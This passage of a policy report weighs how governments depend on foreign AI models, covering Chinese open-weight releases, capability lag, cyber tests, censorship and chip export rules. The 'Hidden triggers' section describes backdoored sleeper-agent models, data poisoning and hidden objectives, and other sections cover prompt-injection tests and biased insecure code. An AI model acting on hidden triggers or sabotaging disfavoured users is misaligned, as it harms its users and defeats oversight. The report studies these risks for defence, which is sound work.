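The case for continued releases is that they bring China benefits that would be hard to replace. Foreign developers build on Chinese models, American companies have to compete with free products, and China gets credit for sharing. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also describes a diverse group of Chinese open-weight developers, of which there are many, so one company's decision to close its models would not end the supply. But all of these developers need permission from the same government. If it stopped releases, their diversity would not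 help, and American open-weight models would be the main alternative, though a weaker one.

Slower and more selective publication therefore seems more likely than a complete stop. Beijing could block the release of models with strong hacking abilities and allow the rest, or let companies sell a model for some months before publishing it. Smaller models will probably stay free in almost any case, since the draft targets the largest and most capable ones.

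The US government can slow the releases too. Moonshot trains partly on computers outside China and expects that losing access to them entirely would lengthen the gap between its major models from the usual six months to twelve or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhou reports that Anthropic has also made its models harder to distill, for example by preventing users from altering the record of a conversation. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, Rhodium Group considers it most likely that American policy will end up between strict enforcement and a deal with China.

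Slower releases would leave holders relying on older models, even if neither government banned anything. If a developer publishes a model every six months, the newest copy that anyone can hold is three months old on average. If it publishes every twelve months, the average age is six months. If each release also waits two months for a Chinese licence after the model goes on sale, the average age rises to eight months, more than twice the original figure. The holder would still have a working model throughout.

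Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* recommends that businesses stop assuming every future Chinese release will be downloadable, keep a backup supplier and avoid products that work with only one family of models. Gradient Flow expects the earliest warning to come from how Chinese developers release their next models, not from a sudden ban. One such sign would be a growing gap between the day a model goes on sale and the day its weights appear. The gap was eleven days for Kimi K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro.

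## What tests of the models show

If developers release new open-weight models more slowly, the harm to anyone relying on an older copy depends on how far it has fallen behind the best models. Researchers measure that gap by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They also test downloaded models for political bias and security flaws, because a developer could train harmful behavior into the weights before publishing them.

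### How far behind open weights are

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones use much the same method. Researchers find the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score and measure the time between the two releases. Raschka does this with a general index of ability, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

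Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. Two government bodies have also published results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

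| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
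| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven months on the network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities. In 2025, AISI estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months based on internal tests.

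GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and the two best closed models score 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Epoch scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Epoch's comparison is probably safer to rely on, because Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer.

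A ministry should probably expect open models to lag further behind on its own work than most of these figures suggest, because its documents and programs, like the questions in a private test, aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

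The lag has shrunk since 2024, though not steadily. Epoch estimated it that year at 5 to 22 months, a figure that Özcan and colleagues cite. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported a longer lag for one leading Chinese model that spring. Dborin's *Prediction* extended one trend line and got a lag of zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

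### Kimi K3 in British and American tests

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the weights came out, is the most detailed official comparison for a model of K3's size.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning software flaws into attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model scores more points the further it gets. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

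The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

These scores come with several caveats. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cybersecurity rating is very uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. A difference of a few points on that test may mean little, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% in a report two weeks earlier. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

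The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those filters on. For a foreign customer doing security work, the gap in practice may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Hugging Face's staff had turned to a Chinese model in July because closed models refused to help them.

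### What a lag in months costs a user

A lag of six months can make no difference to one job and rule out another. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show how widely the loss varies within one model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
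| Fixing reported faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The near-ties in mathematics and science are partly because the tests are easy, which leaves every model little room to do better. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the same pattern over several years. On four tests from 2023, Meta's open Llama 2 averaged 39.9 points against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An open model closed that gap in July 2024, but by then OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o.

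Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts months into length of task, meaning the time a task would take a skilled person. A model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and finds that the limit for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two limits is then

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If a closed model's limit is a 12-hour job, the open model's is a job of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind can do jobs of under 8 hours. That conclusion is too generous, because a model still fails about half the time on jobs near its limit.

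The gap between open and closed models is wider on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models lag by 5.7 months, and that the length of the tasks models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. But one closed model's limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process five times as much text. If open models respond similarly, a user with spare computing power could make up some of the lag by letting its model work longer.

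Cheap models also allow more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a user could run DeepSeek 44 times for the price of one Claude run. Extra attempts help where software can check the answers, as it can with many programming tasks, but much less with a policy paper that an official has to read.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive work. Their prospects are worse in office work that varies from day to day. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including charts and short research articles, and none reliably met its standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, but the open models struggled even with those.

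The case for needing frontier models is strongest in network defence, because attackers can download the same open weights as defenders. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. An army that relies only on open weights gives up that head start, and an army that uses a closed model would lose it if the supplier state cut off access.

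### How a frozen copy ages

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights were released in July. A ministry still running K3 on 3 December, 129 days later, was about 224 days behind. If it had moved to K3.1 Pro in November, it would have been 93 days behind.

A frozen copy of a model falls one day further behind every day, but its disadvantage in ability grows in jumps. The hypothetical User B, whose disadvantage grew by the same amount each month, was a simplification. The best score on Epoch's general index was 169 on 23 October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. A frozen copy therefore fell another 5 points behind in under three weeks, which is more than half the average gap between open and closed models that Epoch AI had earlier put at 8 points. It might then fall no further behind in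 ability for two months.

As long as Beijing allows Chinese developers to release open-weight models, those who hold an older model have plenty of newer ones to move to. *Red Lines* (June 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems.

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before everyone else. The American government also gets early access to some models. If its agencies worked with models three months ahead of the public ones, a ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro would trail those agencies by six months instead of three. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so the ministry may also trail the government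 of China, where its model was made.

### Slanted answers

Moonshot can influence a ministry's own copy only through what is already in the weights or accompanying code when the ministry downloads them.

The best-documented influence is political. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it ran from downloaded weights. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

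Users can train away much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Can Rager and colleagues, later searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for forbidden topics. The full-precision model answered freely, but some of the refusals came back in a compressed copy. Many organisations compress models to save memory, so a ministry should test the exact copy it will use.

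Censorship of this sort matters a lot for a school or a news service. It hardly matters for a program that reads invoices.

### Worse code for disfavoured users

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when requests included certain political details about the customer. Its researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the result. Without political details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong movement, which China bans, although its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the program.

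CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese content rules might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. It did not conclude that anyone had intended the effect. A saboteur would presumably want a larger effect that depended less on words every tester of Chinese models would try. The customer in Tibet is affected the same way whether or not it was intended. The study tested a model from January 2025, so its rates do not describe Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

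In 2025, CAISI also tested how often AI agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read, such as emails. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to obey as those built on leading American models. This weakness makes a model dangerous to use, but it gives the developer no special advantage, because any attacker can send an email. It is also not inherent to open-weight models. In CAISI's 2026 tests, no publicly known attack of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI tailored to each model.

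Governments without their own testers have to rely on what others publish, and American testing has been patchy. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results remained unpublished for months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer publishes results on how models manipulate their answers. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has sections on ability, hijacking and misuse but none on political censorship. A country that uses Chinese models and relies on Washington to check them also becomes dependent on the United States, if only in a minor way.

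### Hidden triggers

A developer could also give a model a backdoor, training it to behave well until it meets a particular word, date or type of customer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained against bad answers they had provoked, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and hid the behaviour better.

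Someone other than the developer could also plant the trigger. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, however much other text the models had trained on. Closed models are also trained on text from the internet, so renting access to one does not remove this risk.

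Holding the weights makes it easier to search for backdoors. Anthropic's researchers found that a simple detector, which reads a model's internal activity, almost always detected when their "sleeper agents", models trained to have backdoors, were about to misbehave. They cautioned that backdoors planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth failed with only the access an ordinary customer would have.

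A ministry with Kimi K3 is somewhere between those teams, because it has the weights but not the data. It also has a far larger model to search than they did. Microsoft researchers published a scanner for backdoors in February 2026, but they tested it only on models with up to 14 billion weights, and K3 has 200 times as many.

If a ministry tries 10,000 typical requests and finds no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that sabotage affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of that type. But such a test provides almost no evidence about whether a secret phrase could trigger sabotage. A three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of a trillion combinations, too many to test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for some simple kinds of model, no practical test can find a well-made backdoor, even with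 access to the weights, if certain mathematical problems are hard. It is unknown whether this result extends to a model like K3.

Inspection can confirm that a file is the one the developer published, measure how a model treats chosen topics and customers, and find some kinds of backdoor, but it cannot yet show that a large model has no backdoors. A careful army would assume that one might exist and limit the damage it could do, for instance by keeping the model off the internet and having people or a model from another country check the code it writes.

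### The same questions about a rented model

Customers of a closed model usually cannot inspect the weights for backdoors, and their tests of its behaviour go out of date whenever the supplier changes something. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Anthropic said that in the worst hour they affected 16% of requests to one model. Both changes were apparently unintended, and customers could not prevent them.

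If a supplier secretly gave one ministry a weaker hosted model, the ministry would have no file to compare with anyone else's. Moonshot publishes the same weights for everyone, so a backdoor aimed at one ministry would be in every copy, including those in China, and any researcher might find it years later. The risk of discovery deters tampering, but less so if the trigger is so specific that nobody else would ever set it off.

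Closed models still did better on most of the tests of political bias and hijacking, and a company from an allied country may have less reason to sabotage a ministry than one from a rival country. The ministry's choice is partly between a supplier it trusts more and a model it can check more thoroughly. Test results for a downloaded model stay valid as long as the ministry keeps using the same unmodified copy in the same way, but it has to repeat the tests when it downloads a new version.

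## What countries have done, and what they still import

Governments that worry about relying on foreign AI are mostly buying computers, and most of the chips in those computers are American. The best count of government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China is an index from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The first edition, from April 2026, listed 139 projects, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 184 by June.

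### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project if it has material government support, an explicit national purpose and a substantial investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the minimum public contribution is $2 million for computing and $250,000 for models and data. CNAS leaves out governments that only buy access to a commercial model, so a ministry that pays for Claude does not appear, while one that fine-tunes Llama may. The index therefore can't be used to compare how many governments rent models with how many hold copies.

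Computing accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. More than three-fifths of the national computing and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or about half of all the computing and model projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the computing projects.

Reliance on American chips is probably higher than the index shows. The index lists only Korean partners for South Korea's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, but the same entry records that SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. A Spanish project for a health supercomputer lists only Spanish and European partners, but its chips have not yet been specified. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two editions, though some of that rise may come from projects whose planned purchases have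 not been announced.

The index also includes projects that governments have only announced. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many such efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

Only 25 of about 63 model projects name an existing model they build on. Llama is the most common, used in 14 of them, followed by models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen.

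About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign providers. These models are far from the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. But they can be cheap to train. SK Telecom's main training run took about 73 days, and the computing would cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for slightly older chips. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to that.

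### Singapore changes its base model

Singapore provides the best evidence on how hard it is to change supplier. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes a family of models for South-East Asian languages called SEA-LION. It trained the first version from scratch in 2023 and built the second on Meta's Llama in 2024. In August 2025 it released a version built on Google's Gemma, and in November another built on Alibaba's Qwen, which was trained on a great deal of Asian text. AI Singapore kept several base models in use, although news reports presented the Qwen release as Singapore dropping Meta for Alibaba.

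The adaptation reportedly used more than 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, about 0.3% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba had trained the original. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, so for a model with 32 billion weights:

6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 calculations

An Nvidia H100 performing 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would need about 13,000 hours, which costs less than $30,000 at $2 an hour. The full cost was certainly higher, and Alibaba helped with the work. But AI Singapore already had regional text and tests from earlier versions, which it could use with any base model. A government that wants to be able to leave a supplier cheaply should probably invest in its own data and tests.

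SEA-LION is an easy case, because nobody had to clear it for secret material.

### Europe, Ukraine and the Gulf

European projects have also changed base models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, counts six projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. But BgGPT moved to Gemma in late 2024, and PLLuM also has versions built on Llama. No new project in the index chose Mistral during the rest of 2025, although European politicians often talked about AI sovereignty that year. Switzerland and Spain trained their own models instead.

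In December 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry and the phone company Kyivstar chose Gemma as the base for a national model, partly because it handles Ukrainian well. They planned to train it first on Google's computers and later run it on machines in Ukraine. Running it there would protect Ukraine from a suspended account, but Russia can bomb a Ukrainian data centre much more easily than one abroad. A country at war might want copies both at home and abroad.

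The United Arab Emirates combines American chips with Chinese weights. In September 2025 it released K2-Think, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, a few months after announcing a huge data centre campus with American partners. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the country had accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its partnership with the United States. Downloading Qwen does not require cooperation with Alibaba.

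In 2025, Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The US government presumably cared more about the chips than about the free model.

### Two military buyers

France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, under which Mistral's models run on French-controlled infrastructure. For its most secret work, the ministry has a supercomputer with no internet connection. No foreign supplier can suspend a model on that machine, and a French developer is unlikely to be ordered to stop supplying the French army. But the American company HPE built the supercomputer with France's Orange, using Nvidia chips.

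The ministry also gets a less capable model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more per token.

The American government also worries about suppliers that could disable its AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It tells military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from diverse suppliers. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

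A week later, an order from the same government led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the memorandum adopts the policy they recommend to countries that depend on the United States. But those countries can't simply copy it. A clause against cut-offs is worth much more to the Pentagon than to them, because the Pentagon and its supplier are under the same government. The Pentagon can also diversify using only American suppliers, while a foreign army needs at least one supplier that an American order would not reach.

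The cases differ in who controls the next model, but they all rely on American chips.

| Project | Who holds the copy | Who controls the next base model | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, Singapore | AI Singapore | Google, Alibaba or another developer | American |
| National model, Ukraine | The ministry and Kyivstar, once it moves to Ukraine | Google | American, at first in Google's data centres |
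| PLLuM, Poland | The Polish consortium | Mistral, Meta or another developer | American |
| Military use of Mistral, France | The ministry | Mistral | American |
| A.X K1, South Korea | SK Telecom | SK Telecom | American |

### The machines Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot recommends closely linked groups of 64 or more chips to serve Kimi K3 efficiently to many people, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $1.9 million to $3.2 million. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip because it gets no bulk discount.

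The same cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. At the same power per chip, 64 chips would need 83 to 115 kilowatts, and a year of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $110,000 to $150,000. A backup site would double the cost of the machines. Five engineers at $150,000 each would add $750,000 a year, so over four years the staff could cost as much as the chips.

A ministry could afford this, but it would need foreign companies to supply the chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology.

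Chinese chips are the main alternative to American ones. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released. A ministry that ran DeepSeek's models on these chips would avoid American chipmakers, but it would depend on China for both new models and new hardware.

### The November rule on remote access

The United States tightened its chip controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in its announcement that companies should not be able to avoid restrictions on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

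Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main test. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule treats Macau the same way. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

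The rule mainly hurts Chinese developers that rent chips abroad, such as Moonshot. It could delay their next free models, even for users in countries not named in the rule. Apart from that possible delay, a French ministry with 64 chips for its own staff could ignore the remote-access test.

Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have a more direct problem because exporting advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary decided these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of passing chips on to others. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

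Companies headquartered in the United States that meet certain conditions are exempt from the new requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company could therefore add chips in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean ministry could buy its own. Whatever the intention, this favours renting from an American host over running a model independently.

The rule also lets Washington learn more about data centres abroad. Those that serve companies in the embargoed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule can be read as an example of both effects that Farrell and Newman describe, since the American government can use its control of chips to collect information as well as to refuse sales.

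### Losing chips and losing a service

CNAS warns that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer" of American technology to another. CNAS is right that the supplier is still American, but it neglects how fast the United States can do harm.

On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance on advanced chips for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. It confirmed that selling them such chips in third countries required a licence, but it let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had. Twelve days later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, and customers lost Fable 5 the same evening. The letter therefore restricted allies' access to a model more severely than the guidance restricted the use of chips already installed by companies the United States distrusts.

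Holland & Knight (2026) note that the permission lasts only "until further notice" and that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator. Under the November rule, data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could block future purchases but would not shut down the machines they already have.

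Suppose a ministry needs 64 chips, has bought 80, and can't replace any after its chip supply is cut off. If 5% of the working chips fail each year (an invented figure), it will still have 65 after four years. If 10% fail, it will fall below 64 early in the third year, and its service will then slow down gradually, whereas a service that relied on a rented model would stop on the day access was cut off.

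A chip embargo does little to the copy of a model already in use, but it can prevent a user from running the next version, even when the developer publishes it. The ministry's machines might be too small for the next model long before they break. Kimi K2 had one trillion weights and K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the version after K3 grows as much, a ministry under embargo could download it for free but lack the hardware to run it.

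This difference in speed would shrink if installed chips needed regular permission to operate. A Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips to catch smuggling, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Tracking alone would not let Washington disable chips, and there is no public evidence that it can turn off Nvidia chips remotely. But a buyer planning for a crisis should check what data its machines send, and to whom.

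### Does a Chinese model swap one dependence for another?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that "uncritical adoption" of Chinese open-weight models merely replaces one dependence with another. This is largely right about future versions, which would still come from Chinese developers, but wrong about the copy already in use. A European ministry that switched from Claude to Kimi would change its dependence on chips very little, because it already relied on American chips through Anthropic and would now buy them itself.

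The think tank wants European governments to direct more of their purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to European open-weight developers. A tenth of one per cent would be €2 billion a year. That is substantial compared with the $1 billion to $3 billion that projections cited by Woodward and Rogoyski give for training one frontier model in late 2027, though it would be revenue shared among several companies, not a budget for one training run. The think tank sensibly opposes compulsory purchases of open models, since closed ones will stay better for many jobs. It also warns against relying on Mistral alone.

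Kostanyan's article for the World Economic Forum is more enthusiastic about open weights in general. It cites an estimate that three suppliers handle about 88% of American companies' paid requests to AI models, and compares this to planting one variety of corn across a country, where a single disease can ruin the harvest. Kostanyan's employer develops open-weight models and would benefit if readers agreed. The argument about concentration is still sound, but it also applies to open weights. If most governments ran Qwen, they would all be exposed to its flaws, and most already rely on Nvidia's chips.

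Kostanyan's comparison with owning and renting works well for the copy of a model that a country already has. It works less well over time, because the country may need a better model every six months, and homeowners rarely need to replace a house that often.

### The telecoms comparison

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, bases the comparison with Chinese telecoms equipment partly on Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. It later brought in another Chinese company, Huawei, as a second supplier to regain bargaining power.

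The comparison fails for the weights themselves, as Sharma acknowledges. Ethiopia had to keep paying for its network and could not copy it. Installed equipment is also expensive to replace. The American programme to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks began with $1.9 billion, grew to $4.98 billion in approved costs and remains unfinished after six years. By contrast, Sharma calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper", and SEA-LION's developers released versions on two different base models three months apart.

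It holds better when a country gets a whole system from China. Free weights may come with Huawei's cloud, Chinese chips, state loans and courses that teach engineers to use them. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model with a number format it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. If models began to work much better on those chips, countries that downloaded them for free could end up spending heavily on Chinese hardware. For now, moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, according to Sharma.

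Outside China, Nvidia is probably the supplier whose position most resembles Huawei's in telecoms. It sells expensive equipment that many national projects cannot easily replace, and engineers have spent years learning its software. Sharma notes that Nvidia is also the American company most eager for sovereign AI deals, because it wants to sell chips.

A government can take only the useful part of the Chinese offer. It could download Qwen, buy its machines through open competition and require its engineers to learn to run a model from another country as well. Ethiopia had no comparable option in 2006, because no Western lender would finance its network on terms the country accepted.

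### Two suppliers and a stored copy

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that an organisation use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They say it should store the weights itself, have enough computers in its own country to run them, and regularly practise switching. If it then lost a supplier, its service would get worse but would not stop.

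The main difficulty is finding a second supplier. Few European armies would send secret requests to a Chinese company's servers, so most would choose two American suppliers, or an American one and Mistral.

As an invented example, suppose each American supplier has a 4% chance per year of failing a customer for its own reasons, and a separate 1% chance exists that a government order stops them all. A customer with one supplier then has about a 5% chance of losing its model each year. With two suppliers, the chance of losing both is about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the government order, so a third American supplier would hardly help. The stored copy covers most of the remaining risk.

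An untested fallback may fail when it is needed. Staff may have written their instructions for Claude, the software may call a search tool that only the rented model can use, and the person who set up the server may have left. A useful drill would be to disconnect the rented model for a working day, send the real work to the stored one and record what goes wrong. An army should also get the stored model cleared for secret material in advance, because clearance could take longer than the Fable 5 cut-off lasted.

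Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would spend from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on machines to run models for its government and critical infrastructure. They say a state with little money would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing basic weaknesses in its networks than by training a model.

A smaller fallback model may be good enough for much of the work, since sorting security alerts and reviewing code do not always need a frontier model. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's own model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100. A ministry that could not afford 64 chips for Kimi K3 could buy two H100s, keep one as a spare, and still have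 a model to use if it lost access to the one it rents.
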